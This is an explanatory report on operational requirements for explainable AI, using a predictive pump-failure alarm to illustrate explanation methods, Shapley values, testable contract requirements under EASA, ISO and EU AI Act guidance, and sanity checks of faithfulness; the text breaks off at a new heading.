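# Operational requirements for explainable AI: action, safety certification, user trust and robustness

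## What deployers want explanations for, and the kinds of explanation

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops ways of showing people why an AI system produced a given output, or how the system behaves in general. It developed around machine learning, in which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of these numbers, and people with access to them learn little from reading them. An explanation is information about the model that a particular reader can use, and different readers need it for quite different tasks.

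Much of the demand for explanations comes from deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, which are often not the developers that built them. A bank has to give a refused applicant a reason, while a hospital wants its physicians to catch the system's mistakes. An explanation that meets one of these needs can be useless for another.

### Four questions about one alarm

A plant might run a model on the sensor readings from its pumps. Every few minutes the model outputs the probability that each pump will fail within the week, and any probability above 0.50 sets off an alarm. One afternoon the probability for one pump reaches 0.60.

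A maintenance engineer wants to know what to fix, because a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft and a blocked inlet each call for different parts and a different length of shutdown. A control room operator has less time and only has to decide whether to believe an alarm when the last two were false. Researchers call the operator's aim appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

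The developer wants to know whether the model arrived at 0.60 for the right reason. Suppose the worst-maintained pumps in the training data all had an older make of sensor. A model can then score well by relying on the make of sensor, a pattern engineers call a shortcut, but it will go wrong at any plant that fits new sensors to old pumps. The safety authority may never see this alarm. It has to decide whether to approve the system for every pump and condition within its intended use.

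Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed a research scientist at a manufacturer who had built a model to detect abnormal operation in oil pumps. "Stopping the pump will cost money," the scientist said, and a manager will ask why it stopped. Without a reason from the model, staff could prepare some paperwork but might not be able to make the best argument for stopping the pump. A reason could also help them prevent the same failure next time.

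All four people could be given the same explanation, that vibration contributed 0.30 to the predicted probability and bearing temperature contributed 0.20. This would partly reassure the developer, because both are physically sensible signs of trouble, but one alarm is weak evidence about a model that will issue thousands. The engineer would know which sensors to look at but would still have to find out what is making the pump shake. The figures would help the operator less than they seem to, because a false alarm from a loose sensor mounting could produce similar figures. The safety authority would learn almost nothing, because it needs error rates across operating conditions and an argument about what happens when the model is wrong.

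*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar mismatch in lending. One organisation in the study produced a percentage breakdown of this type for credit models. Risk analysts used it before launch to check that the model relied on the features a human would use. Customer-support staff could use the same figures to explain a decision to an applicant, who might be told that 55% of it came from their age. An analyst can act on that figure, for example by delaying the launch, but the applicant cannot.

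### What each kind of explanation puts out

Methods are plentiful. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), which draws on 30 survey papers, counts more than 100 algorithms for explaining a model after training, and about 82% of them appear in fewer than five of the surveys. For a deployer the algorithm matters less than the sort of thing that comes out of it, and there are only a handful of those. For the pump alarm they might look like this (the readings are invented):

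| Kind | Output | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Vibration +0.30, temperature +0.20 | One alarm |
| Heatmap | A thermal-camera image with the bearing housing highlighted | One alarm |
| Counterfactual explanation | "At 71 °C instead of 83 °C, no alarm" | One alarm |
| Similar examples | Records of three earlier pumps with readings like these, two of which failed | One alarm |
| Interpretable model | The complete rule: alarm if vibration exceeds 7 mm/s and temperature exceeds 80 °C | The whole model |
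| Self-explanation | A paragraph of text that gives bearing wear as the reason | Usually one alarm |
| Reading of internal activity | A list of internal signals that were active, one of them labelled "bearing wear" | One alarm or the whole model |

A feature is a single input, such as one sensor reading, and a *feature attribution* gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. Perturbation methods find these shares by altering or hiding features and recording how the output changes. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which Bhatt and colleagues describe as an infinitesimal perturbation.

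A *heatmap* is a feature attribution drawn over an image. One company in the Bhatt study detected drivers' facial expressions from video and used heatmaps to check that its smile detector depended on the mouth. The heatmaps also showed the developers that their detector for raised cheeks depended on the mouth too, because people raise their cheeks when they smile.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the method looks for the nearest input $c$ that gets a different result:

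$$\min_{c}\; d(x,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)\neq f(x)$$

The result depends heavily on the distance measure $d$, and there is no natural way to weigh a degree of temperature against a millimetre per second of vibration. The search can also return a pump that could not exist, or an impossible change, such as making the pump ten years younger. A healthcare organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed dealt with this by guiding the search with its training data and letting domain experts set constraints. Even a feasible counterfactual describes only how to change the model's output. For example, pointing a fan at the temperature sensor would silence the alarm without repairing the worn bearing.

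Explanation by *similar examples* returns past cases. The simple version retrieves the training cases whose readings most resemble the present ones. A more ambitious version looks for the training cases that most influenced the output, by estimating how the model's error on the present case would change if a given training case had counted for slightly more. That estimate is slow because it needs second derivatives of the training error over all the model's parameters. An insurer in the Bhatt study tried this version to show drivers which earlier customers had shaped their premiums. The computation took too long to be usable, and many of the influential customers were outliers who affected everybody's premium and were very unlike the driver in question.

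A reader can follow the entire calculation of an *interpretable model*, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. The model is its own explanation, so nobody has to test the explanation's faithfulness (whether it is true to the model), which is in doubt for all the other kinds of explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but add that there is no known way to build an interpretable language model. Hong and colleagues point out that a linear model with very many variables, or a rule list with very many conditions, is still hard for a human to understand, even though its structure is transparent.

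A language model can generate a *self-explanation*, which states reasons for its output in words, either after the answer or as intermediate steps before it. Operators need no training to read one. But the model generates these reasons as it generates any other text, and they can be coherent, even technically sound, without having played any part in the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues give this warning about generative models in general. If a plant adds a language model to comment on its pump alarms, the comments are not strictly self-explanations, because a different model produces the alarms.

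*Readings of internal activity* start from the numbers a model computes between input and output. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that re-expresses those numbers as a few active signals out of a very large set. Researchers then label each signal by examining which inputs activate it. Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious and tries to reconstruct the calculation itself. Deployers can also try to steer a model's behaviour by adjusting the autoencoder's signals, though this worked less well than simpler methods in tests from 2024 and 2025 that Moshkovitz and colleagues cite.

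### How a Shapley value comes about

The attributions of 0.30 and 0.20 are Shapley values, which Bhatt and colleagues and later surveys found in wide use. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to solve a problem in game theory, how to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. When the formula is applied to a model, the features are the members and the prediction is the gain.

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the group $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

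$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to a group of features already known. The fraction in front is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly that group comes before $i$. The sum is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orderings.

Two features have two possible orders. Suppose the predicted probability of failure is 0.10 with no feature known, 0.30 with vibration alone, 0.20 with temperature alone and 0.60 with both.

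| Order of arrival | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60. Shapley values always have this property, which engineers call completeness. It was the criterion for judging explanations in three of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list.

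The averaging hides how the two readings act together. Vibration alone raises the probability by 0.20 and temperature alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50, so 0.20 of the increase appears only when both readings are known. The formula splits that 0.20 equally between the two readings and reports a single number for each. For the maintenance engineer, the combination may be the whole diagnosis, since a bearing that is hot and shaking can have a different fault from one that only shakes.

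Computing $v(S)$ also requires choosing values for the hidden features, because most models cannot run with an input missing. The software typically takes these values from other pumps. If vibration and temperature normally rise together, this produces combinations of readings that never occur in practice, such as violent shaking with a cold bearing, and the model's outputs for these combinations enter the average. A data scientist whom Bhatt and colleagues quote was stuck on this problem of how to attribute importance when features are correlated.

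Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because two features form four groups but thirty sensors form more than a billion. SHAP, the usual software, therefore offers approximations for complex models, such as sampling or weighted regression. A data scientist at a bank told Hong and colleagues that the results were consistent from run to run, though still only an estimate. The same person had found LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the outputs around a single case, "highly volatile". One of the organisations in the Bhatt study had also become dissatisfied with LIME, because its explanations did not fit human intuition. That is a weaker complaint, because if a model departs from human intuition, an accurate explanation of it will too.

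### One output or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the model's general behaviour global. An operator judging an alarm needs a local explanation. Developers and safety authorities mostly need global explanations, which most popular methods do not provide. None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a global method, though some had studied such methods in research.

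An interpretable model itself provides a global explanation. For other models, engineers can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the complex one and then read the surrogate instead, in the hope that the imitation is close where it matters. They can also combine local explanations. The credit-risk organisation in the Bhatt study planned to average its Shapley values over all applicants with the same predicted result, so that analysts could see what mattered most, on average, in a refusal. If a high reading raises the prediction for half the pumps and lowers it for the rest, the plain average can be near zero even though the feature matters in every case, so engineers usually average the absolute values.

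This works for tables of data because a column means the same thing in every row. A given pixel, however, can show a mouth in one frame and a headrest in another, so the company with the smile detector could examine the heatmaps for one video but had no way to combine them over 100 million frames. Its engineers considered grouping similar heatmaps and labelling each group, but people would still have had to do the labelling by hand.

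### Who was using explanations around 2020

Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. About twenty were data scientists, mainly in technology and finance, whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled with debugging and wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, or whether 5 features might do as well as 60. Several wanted warnings when live data drifted from the training data. Others needed reasons to give customers, or evidence for the internal audits that financial regulation requires.

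The other thirty or so people came from organisations that were further along. There, the machine-learning engineers who had built the models were the main readers of explanations, which they used before launch to check that a model depended on sensible features. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators came second. The people the systems helped make decisions about were rarely among the readers.

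Many of these organisations wanted to reach them but gave reasons for not doing so. Explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, and since the organisations treated the expert's view as the truth, some had an expert vet each explanation before anyone else saw it. Some methods were too slow to run live, and others risked revealing the training data. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, and about half were academic or non-profit themselves. If explanations stayed with the engineers even at these organisations, ordinary deployers had probably not shared them more widely.

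Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, recruited through acquaintances and referrals. They divide the people involved with a model into builders, who make it; breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, who look for faults in it; and consumers, who act on its output. In the pump plant, the developer is a builder and the safety authority resembles an auditor. The maintenance engineer and the operator are both consumers, although they want different things.

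Much of the model builders' work was using explanations to persuade compliance departments and sceptical managers, and many said that convincing others often took priority over satisfying themselves. Consumers wanted explanations they could act on. At one bank, representatives pressed for explanations that would help them turn declined loans into accepted ones. A data scientist in healthcare learned that physicians wanted to see the five things they always look at rather than a ranking of 200 features. Most of the evidence about consumers' needs is second-hand, however, because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers.

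### What has changed

Explanation work has since become organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the studies from before 2022, team members improvised explanations with little guidance. Studies since 2023 increasingly describe companies that set explicit goals for explainability, audit their models against those goals and assign the work to named people. Practitioners in Germany, for example, reported formal requirements from regulation, clients and their own risk management. Designers and programme managers now often carry findings between users and engineers. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) likewise presents explanation at work as a team effort, in which a human intermediary passes explanations on to the people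 affected.

All this evidence is about procedures, and a company can have goals, audits and job titles for explainability and still produce explanations that help nobody. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments, and Deng and colleagues note repeated findings that practitioners misread or mistrust the analyses they get.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was still the most popular approach, at 71%, but its users were spread over 16 techniques. About half of respondents had picked a method because it was easy to implement, and 29% because rigorous research backed it. 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The intended audience seems to have widened since 2020, with 62% of respondents writing explanations for machine-learning specialists, 50% for experts in other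 fields and 29% for non-experts (they could give more than one answer). Seven in ten respondents were academics and fewer than one in five worked in industry, so these figures are weak evidence about deployers. This may also be why only 9% gave compliance as a goal, whereas a large share of Hong's interviewees had named it.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 118 firms. Of those using AI, 81% applied some explanation method, 72% used feature importance and 64% used Shapley-based attributions. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology, largely because they had bought models from other companies.

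The two authorities repeated the exercise for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 53% of the firms' most important AI systems were third-party products. Only 24% of firms said they understood these products in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's safety assurances. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and the figures are self-reported.

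Buying a model from a supplier also limits the choice of explanation. A deployer that can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs can still compute perturbation-based attributions and search for counterfactuals. Explanations that use gradients, internal activity or the original training cases are possible only if the supplier provides that information. A plant that buys its pump monitor will get these explanations only if it asks for them in the contract.

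## Writing an explainability requirement that can be tested

With a testable explainability requirement, a plant and its supplier both know in advance which results count as a pass. If the contract requires only that "the system shall be explainable", no supplier can fail, because the requirement does not define failure.

Practising engineers find such requirements hard to write. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to collect, write and check explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature while thinking aloud. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards more familiar system properties, and when writing requirements they were unsure how to make them measurable. When checking the requirements, they often discussed whether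 the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help anyone decide. The study shows how vagueness can persist from collecting requirements to checking them. These are early findings from one company, and only two or three people tried each technique, so they do not show which technique is best.

### Two requirements that fail

According to Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, an explainability requirement must specify who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, in how much detail, and how someone will check it. Specifying too little makes the results inconsistent or hard to validate, while specifying too much can make the requirement infeasible or needlessly restrictive.

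Suppose the plant puts this requirement in the contract: "The alarm system shall give users clear and transparent explanations of its outputs." The supplier delivers a bar chart of all thirty sensors. The supplier's engineers find the chart clear but the operators don't, and the contract provides no way to settle the dispute.

The plant might write a stricter requirement: "For every alarm, the system shall display the SHAP values of all 30 sensors, to three decimal places, within one second." This is easy to test, but a supplier can meet it without helping the operator, who gets thirty numbers and still has to work out whether to believe the alarm. For most complex models, SHAP values are only estimates, so the third decimal place may be noise. The wording also rules out better explanations, such as a short rule or a message that a sensor has come loose.

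### EASA's template

In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024), the European aviation regulator, EASA, set out eight objectives for explanations that people use while they work. The intended readers of these explanations include maintenance engineers as well as pilots and air traffic controllers.

| Objective | What the company seeking approval should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for explanation, for each output that matters to the user's task |
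| EXP-11 | Present explanations in a clear and unambiguous form |
| EXP-12 | Define explanations that let the reader judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of abstraction (how much detail to give) for the task, the situation, the reader's expertise and the general trust in the system |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, where the system allows customisation |
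| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation will be available |
| EXP-16 | Let users ask for an explanation, or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid |

An AI system needs no special explanation if it leaves the user's work unchanged, as a better display of nearby aircraft would. EASA considers the existing rules for interface design sufficient for such systems. Explanation becomes necessary when a person uses the system's output to make a decision, as with a suggestion of where to divert a flight or the pump alarm.

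None of the objectives contains a number, and EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. For a deployer outside aviation, the eight objectives are most useful as a template to fill in with its own specifics.

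### The reader, the decision and the question

The requirement should start by naming one reader and one decision. "Users" is too broad because the operator and the maintenance engineer make different decisions, so each needs a separate requirement.

Even one reader can have several questions. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) gives the example of a judge with a tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judge may want to know whether to use the tool in future cases, or how reliable the score is in the present one. Error rates over many past cases help the judge decide whether to use the tool, but they do not show whether something about this defendant makes the score unreliable.

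Asking people whether they would like an explanation is a poor way to find out what they need. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes because they don't think of the drawbacks. Another approach is to present a situation and ask what the person would want to know. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) report doing this with 16 people for nuclear settings. They separate questions about what a system did from questions about what it cannot do. An operator might ask a robot in a nuclear waste store why it went to one waypoint instead of another. A safety inspector might ask why it can't go to a point too close to a drum, to check that it would refuse.

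In an earlier industrial study that Obaidi and colleagues summarise, interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys produced more needs overall but also more duplicates. Showing participants a list of categories after an open round revealed more needs.

Changing the system can also remove the need for an explanation. Obaidi and colleagues include this option among their types of requirement. If operators keep asking whether a sensor has come loose, a sturdier mounting may help them more than any on-screen message.

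### Content, detail and timing

EASA suggests that the content of an explanation could include the goal of an action, the assumptions behind the training, the weight of each factor, the trade-offs between safety and cost, and the sources of the data. Sources matter in a cockpit because two pilots may be looking at weather data from different sources, and at the pump because a loose vibration sensor can cause a false alarm.

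*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026), which reflects the field as it stood around 2018, distinguishes explanations that only name the inputs a model used from those that also describe how it used them. For example, "vibration" only names an input, while "vibration above 7 mm/s" also gives the threshold. An engineer deciding how far to turn a machine down needs that threshold.

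The amount of detail an explanation should give depends on the time available. EASA notes that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and can slow people down in a critical situation, while a short one may not give them enough to understand. The plant can turn this trade-off into a word limit. Suppose an operator on a busy shift has 30 seconds for a pump alarm and spends 20 of them looking at the instruments. At 200 words a minute, the operator can read about 33 words in the remaining 10 seconds. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 lists information overload as a concern, along with confirmation bias and excessive persuasion.

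EASA's guidance is weak where it treats explanation as a way to persuade users. Under EXP-13, a user with little trust might want more detail in order to build trust and accept the system's decision. That detail does harm if it leads the user to accept a wrong decision. EXP-12 sets a better aim, that the reader can judge the decision. EASA also acknowledges elsewhere that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise trust. A requirement should therefore never use higher trust as its pass criterion.

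When a system should give an explanation depends on what the reader can still do. If an AI system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because lowering the undercarriage changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, a real-time explanation may not help, and the system can give it afterwards or when someone asks.

Training can provide some of the explanation before the system is in use. EASA uses the term *latent explainability* for what users learn in training about how a system works, which lets them work out the reasons for its behaviour themselves. This makes shorter messages possible. For example, operators who have learned that a loose mounting raises the vibration reading but not the temperature can infer from the words "vibration only" that the mounting may be loose. Training goes out of date when the supplier retrains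 the model, so a requirement that relies on it should specify when to repeat the training.

### A validity test and a pass mark

EASA suggests ways of meeting six of the objectives but none for EXP-17, on validity. A contract has to address validity because ISO/IEC TS 6254 accepts explanations that may not reflect how the system reached its decision. It defines a *rationale* as information on which the decision was based and a *justification* as information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it, and it counts both as explanations. A supplier could therefore meet a demand for "explanations as defined in TS 6254" with a plausible account of bearing wear that played no part in the model's calculation. A plant that wants the information the model actually used has to ask for a rationale.

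TS 6254 also defines two properties that a plant could measure. *Behavioural accuracy* is how closely the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions, and *simulatability* is whether people can work out the output by applying the stated criteria in their heads. The specification's stated purpose is to describe methods and guide the choice among them, so the buyer still has to set the pass mark.

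Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) set a stricter standard in *In Terms of Explainability*, where they define a good explanation as one that is correct and measurably helps any member of the target group. This rightly calls for two separate tests, since an explanation can be true but useless, or sound helpful but be false. But they want correctness to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, which a plant will rarely have for a trained network and its surroundings. Testing a sample of operators also can't show that an explanation helps every operator, so in practice the plant has to settle for a success rate.

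A success rate needs a sample size. Suppose the plant wants to be 95% confident that explanations pass the validity test at least 90% of the time. If it tests $n$ alarms and allows $c$ failures, then with $p=0.9$ it needs

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{\,n-k}\;\le\;0.05$$

The left side is the chance that a system with a true success rate of 90% would pass by luck. The plant needs 29 alarms if no failures are allowed, and 61 if two are allowed. The alarms must be a random sample, because a supplier who picks them can pick easy ones.

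### An interpretable model, or an explanation afterwards

The plant can avoid much of the validity problem by buying an interpretable model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that if an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it would equal that model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

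Rudin also disputed the claim that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns. For example, on data from a Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. Rudin proposed that anyone who offers a complex model should also report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, and a contract could easily include this requirement.

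One reply is that the need varies with the use. Sheh and Monteath agree that explanations made afterwards can differ from the model in unknown places, and they want accident investigations and legal compliance to rely on the true reasons. But they think a plausible account can be enough when a service robot has merely surprised someone. Another reply is that an interpretable model may not exist, as with language models, or may be too large to read. Finally, if a complex model does catch more failures, the plant may reasonably accept worse explanations in order to have fewer broken pumps.

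The last reply depends on how much accuracy the plant would lose. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty sets of tabular data. They found no strict trade-off. Their interpretable models were additive, which means that each feature has its own curve and the model adds up the curves:

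$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here $P$ is the predicted probability, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the curve for feature $i$. A reader can inspect every curve, but an additive model can miss the extra effect of features acting together. Suppose a pump's risk of failure is 0.10 when its readings are normal, 0.30 when only vibration is high, 0.20 when only temperature is high and 0.60 when both are. An additive model that matched the first three figures would predict 0.49 when both readings are high, just too low to set off the alarm. Adding a term for the pair of readings corrects this, and people can still read that term as a small grid.

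Complex models have improved too. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) pretrained a large network on artificial tables, and it beat the earlier standard methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. An interpretable model that had matched those methods could now be less accurate than the new network. Benchmark averages can't show which kind of model will work better at a particular plant, so it makes sense to have the supplier test both on the plant's own records.

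### What EU law will require suppliers to hand over

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also cover how deployers should interpret the system's output and the system's ability to provide information that helps explain it. Article 14 will require suppliers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

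Neither article sets a threshold that an explanation must meet, and the phrase "where applicable" is open to interpretation. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that concluded the Act is too abstract to yield specific metrics.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Critical infrastructure is among the uses with the 2027 date, which the amendment postponed from August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also shifted machinery towards its own sector's rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. A pump alarm at a waterworks might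 therefore come under Articles 13 and 14 while one in an ordinary factory might not, so it is safer to put the explainability requirement in the contract.

### The pump alarm on one page

The following requirement is for the control room operator. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reader | Control room operator with no training in machine learning |
| Decision | Within 30 seconds, call maintenance or mark the alarm as false |
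| Question (EXP-10) | Which readings caused this alarm, and are their sensors working? |
| Form (EXP-11) | Plain sentences with the units the operators already use |
| Content (EXP-12) | Probability of failure; the two readings that contributed most, with their normal ranges; the result of an automatic sensor check |
| Detail (EXP-13) | At most 30 words |
| Customisation (EXP-14) | Operators can add a trend graph but cannot hide the sensor check |
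| Timing (EXP-15) | On screen within 2 seconds of the alarm |
| On request (EXP-16) | Within 5 seconds: the contributions of all sensors and three similar past alarms |
| Training | Two hours before first use and again after each retraining of the model; operators must judge 8 of 10 recorded alarms correctly |
| Validity (EXP-17) | For 61 randomly chosen alarms, set the two named readings to normal and rerun the model; the alarm must clear in at least 59 |
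| Usefulness | 20 operators each judge 40 recorded alarms, half real and half false, with explanations for half of each; with explanations they must accept at least 10 percentage points fewer false alarms and miss at most 2 points more real faults |
| Choice of model | The supplier also tests the best interpretable model; the plant accepts a complex one only if it catches at least 5 more failures in 100 at the same false-alarm rate |
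| If a test fails | The plant withholds acceptance until the supplier has corrected the fault and passed on new alarms |

A message that meets the requirement might read: "Failure risk 60%. Vibration 9 mm/s (normal 2–5). Bearing temperature 83 °C (normal 55–70). Both sensors passed their check."

A display that named sensors at random would also pass the validity test if resetting almost any two readings cleared the alarm. The plant should therefore repeat the test with two readings that the message did not name and confirm that the alarm usually stays on. Resetting readings can also create combinations that no real pump produces, a problem that affects Shapley values too.

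The usefulness test yields 200 judgements of false alarms with explanations and 200 without. If operators accept 40% of false alarms without explanations and 30% with them, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{200}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}\approx 0.047$$

A drop of 10 points is about twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the formula implies, though, because the same 20 people made repeated judgements. The evidence on the limit for missed faults is much weaker. If operators miss about 5% of real faults, the standard error is around 2 points, as large as the rise the plant wants to rule out. A plant where a missed fault could injure someone would need several times as many trials.

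## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation can be convincing but false, because people judge it by what they already know about the problem. An engineer who knows that worn bearings run hot will readily accept a heatmap that highlights the bearing. But the model may have relied on the date stamp in the corner of the image, and the heatmap software may highlight any object with a sharp outline.

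*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model and no training data, so its output can't explain any model. Yet its output looked strikingly like the heatmaps from some popular methods, and could highlight the parts of an image that seemed relevant to the prediction.

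Researchers call an explanation plausible if it matches what people expect. Some common tests of faithfulness to the model measure plausibility instead. One checks whether a heatmap falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a heatmap can match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it. Explanations in words carry the same risk. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that justifications that mimic human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding.

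A team almost never has the true explanation to compare with, so it has to combine several indirect tests. A sensible first test is one that can rule out a method altogether.

### Randomise the model

The team replaces the model's weights (the numbers set during training) with random ones, reruns the explanation method on the same inputs and compares the new explanations with the originals. Randomizing the weights removes everything the model learned about pumps, so if the explanations hardly change, they weren't describing anything it had learned.

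Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of a large image classifier in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. The heatmaps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which uses gradients to mark the regions that matter most to a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap even when every weight was random.

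The heatmaps have to be compared numerically. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, adds up the gradients as the input moves from a blank image to the real one. Its heatmap still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. But the randomisation had scrambled the signs, so pixels that had counted for the prediction could now count against it, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survived because the method multiplies the gradients by the input image, which contains the bird.

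In another version of the test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new model on them. The model memorised the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture, even though the model had not learned to recognise digits.

Failing the test isn't always conclusive, because the results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this with images designed for the purpose, on which Guided Backpropagation passed. Passing also proves little. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient, and SHAP and LIME should pass almost automatically because they work from the model's outputs, which change when the weights do. A plant without access to the weights will have to ask its supplier to run the test.

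### Delete the top-ranked inputs

Suppose the model gives a pump a 0.90 probability of failure, and the attribution ranks vibration and bearing temperature highest. The team replaces both readings with typical values and reruns the model. The team then restores the original readings and repeats the test with two sensors chosen at random.

| Readings replaced | Predicted probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
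| None | 0.90 | – |
| The two top-ranked | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Two at random | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The top-ranked pair matters about seven times as much as the random pair, but one random pair could be a fluke. Thirty sensors form only 435 pairs, so the team can try them all. If only four pairs, including the one the attribution named, cut the prediction by 0.55 or more, the named pair is in the top 1%. The team should then repeat the test on a random sample of alarms.

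The reverse test keeps the two top-ranked readings and replaces the other 28. If those two readings are enough to explain the alarm, the prediction should stay close to 0.90. With images, researchers often delete or restore features one at a time, in order of rank, and plot how quickly the prediction changes.

All these tests check the ranking but not the sizes of the attributions. For the sizes, Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues devised. When the changes are deletions, it amounts to

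$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{-S})\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $f(x_{-S})$ is the output after deleting the group of features $S$. The measure is the average squared difference between the drop in output that the attributions predict and the actual drop.

Correct Shapley values can do badly on a deletion test. In the original pump alarm, the Shapley values were 0.30 for vibration and 0.20 for temperature, but deleting only vibration lowers the prediction by 0.40, and deleting only temperature lowers it by 0.30. The differences arise because 0.20 of the prediction depends on having both readings. The Shapley formula splits that 0.20 equally between them, while deleting either reading removes all of it. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if one reading returned to normal should use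 the deletion result rather than the Shapley value.

### When deletion misleads

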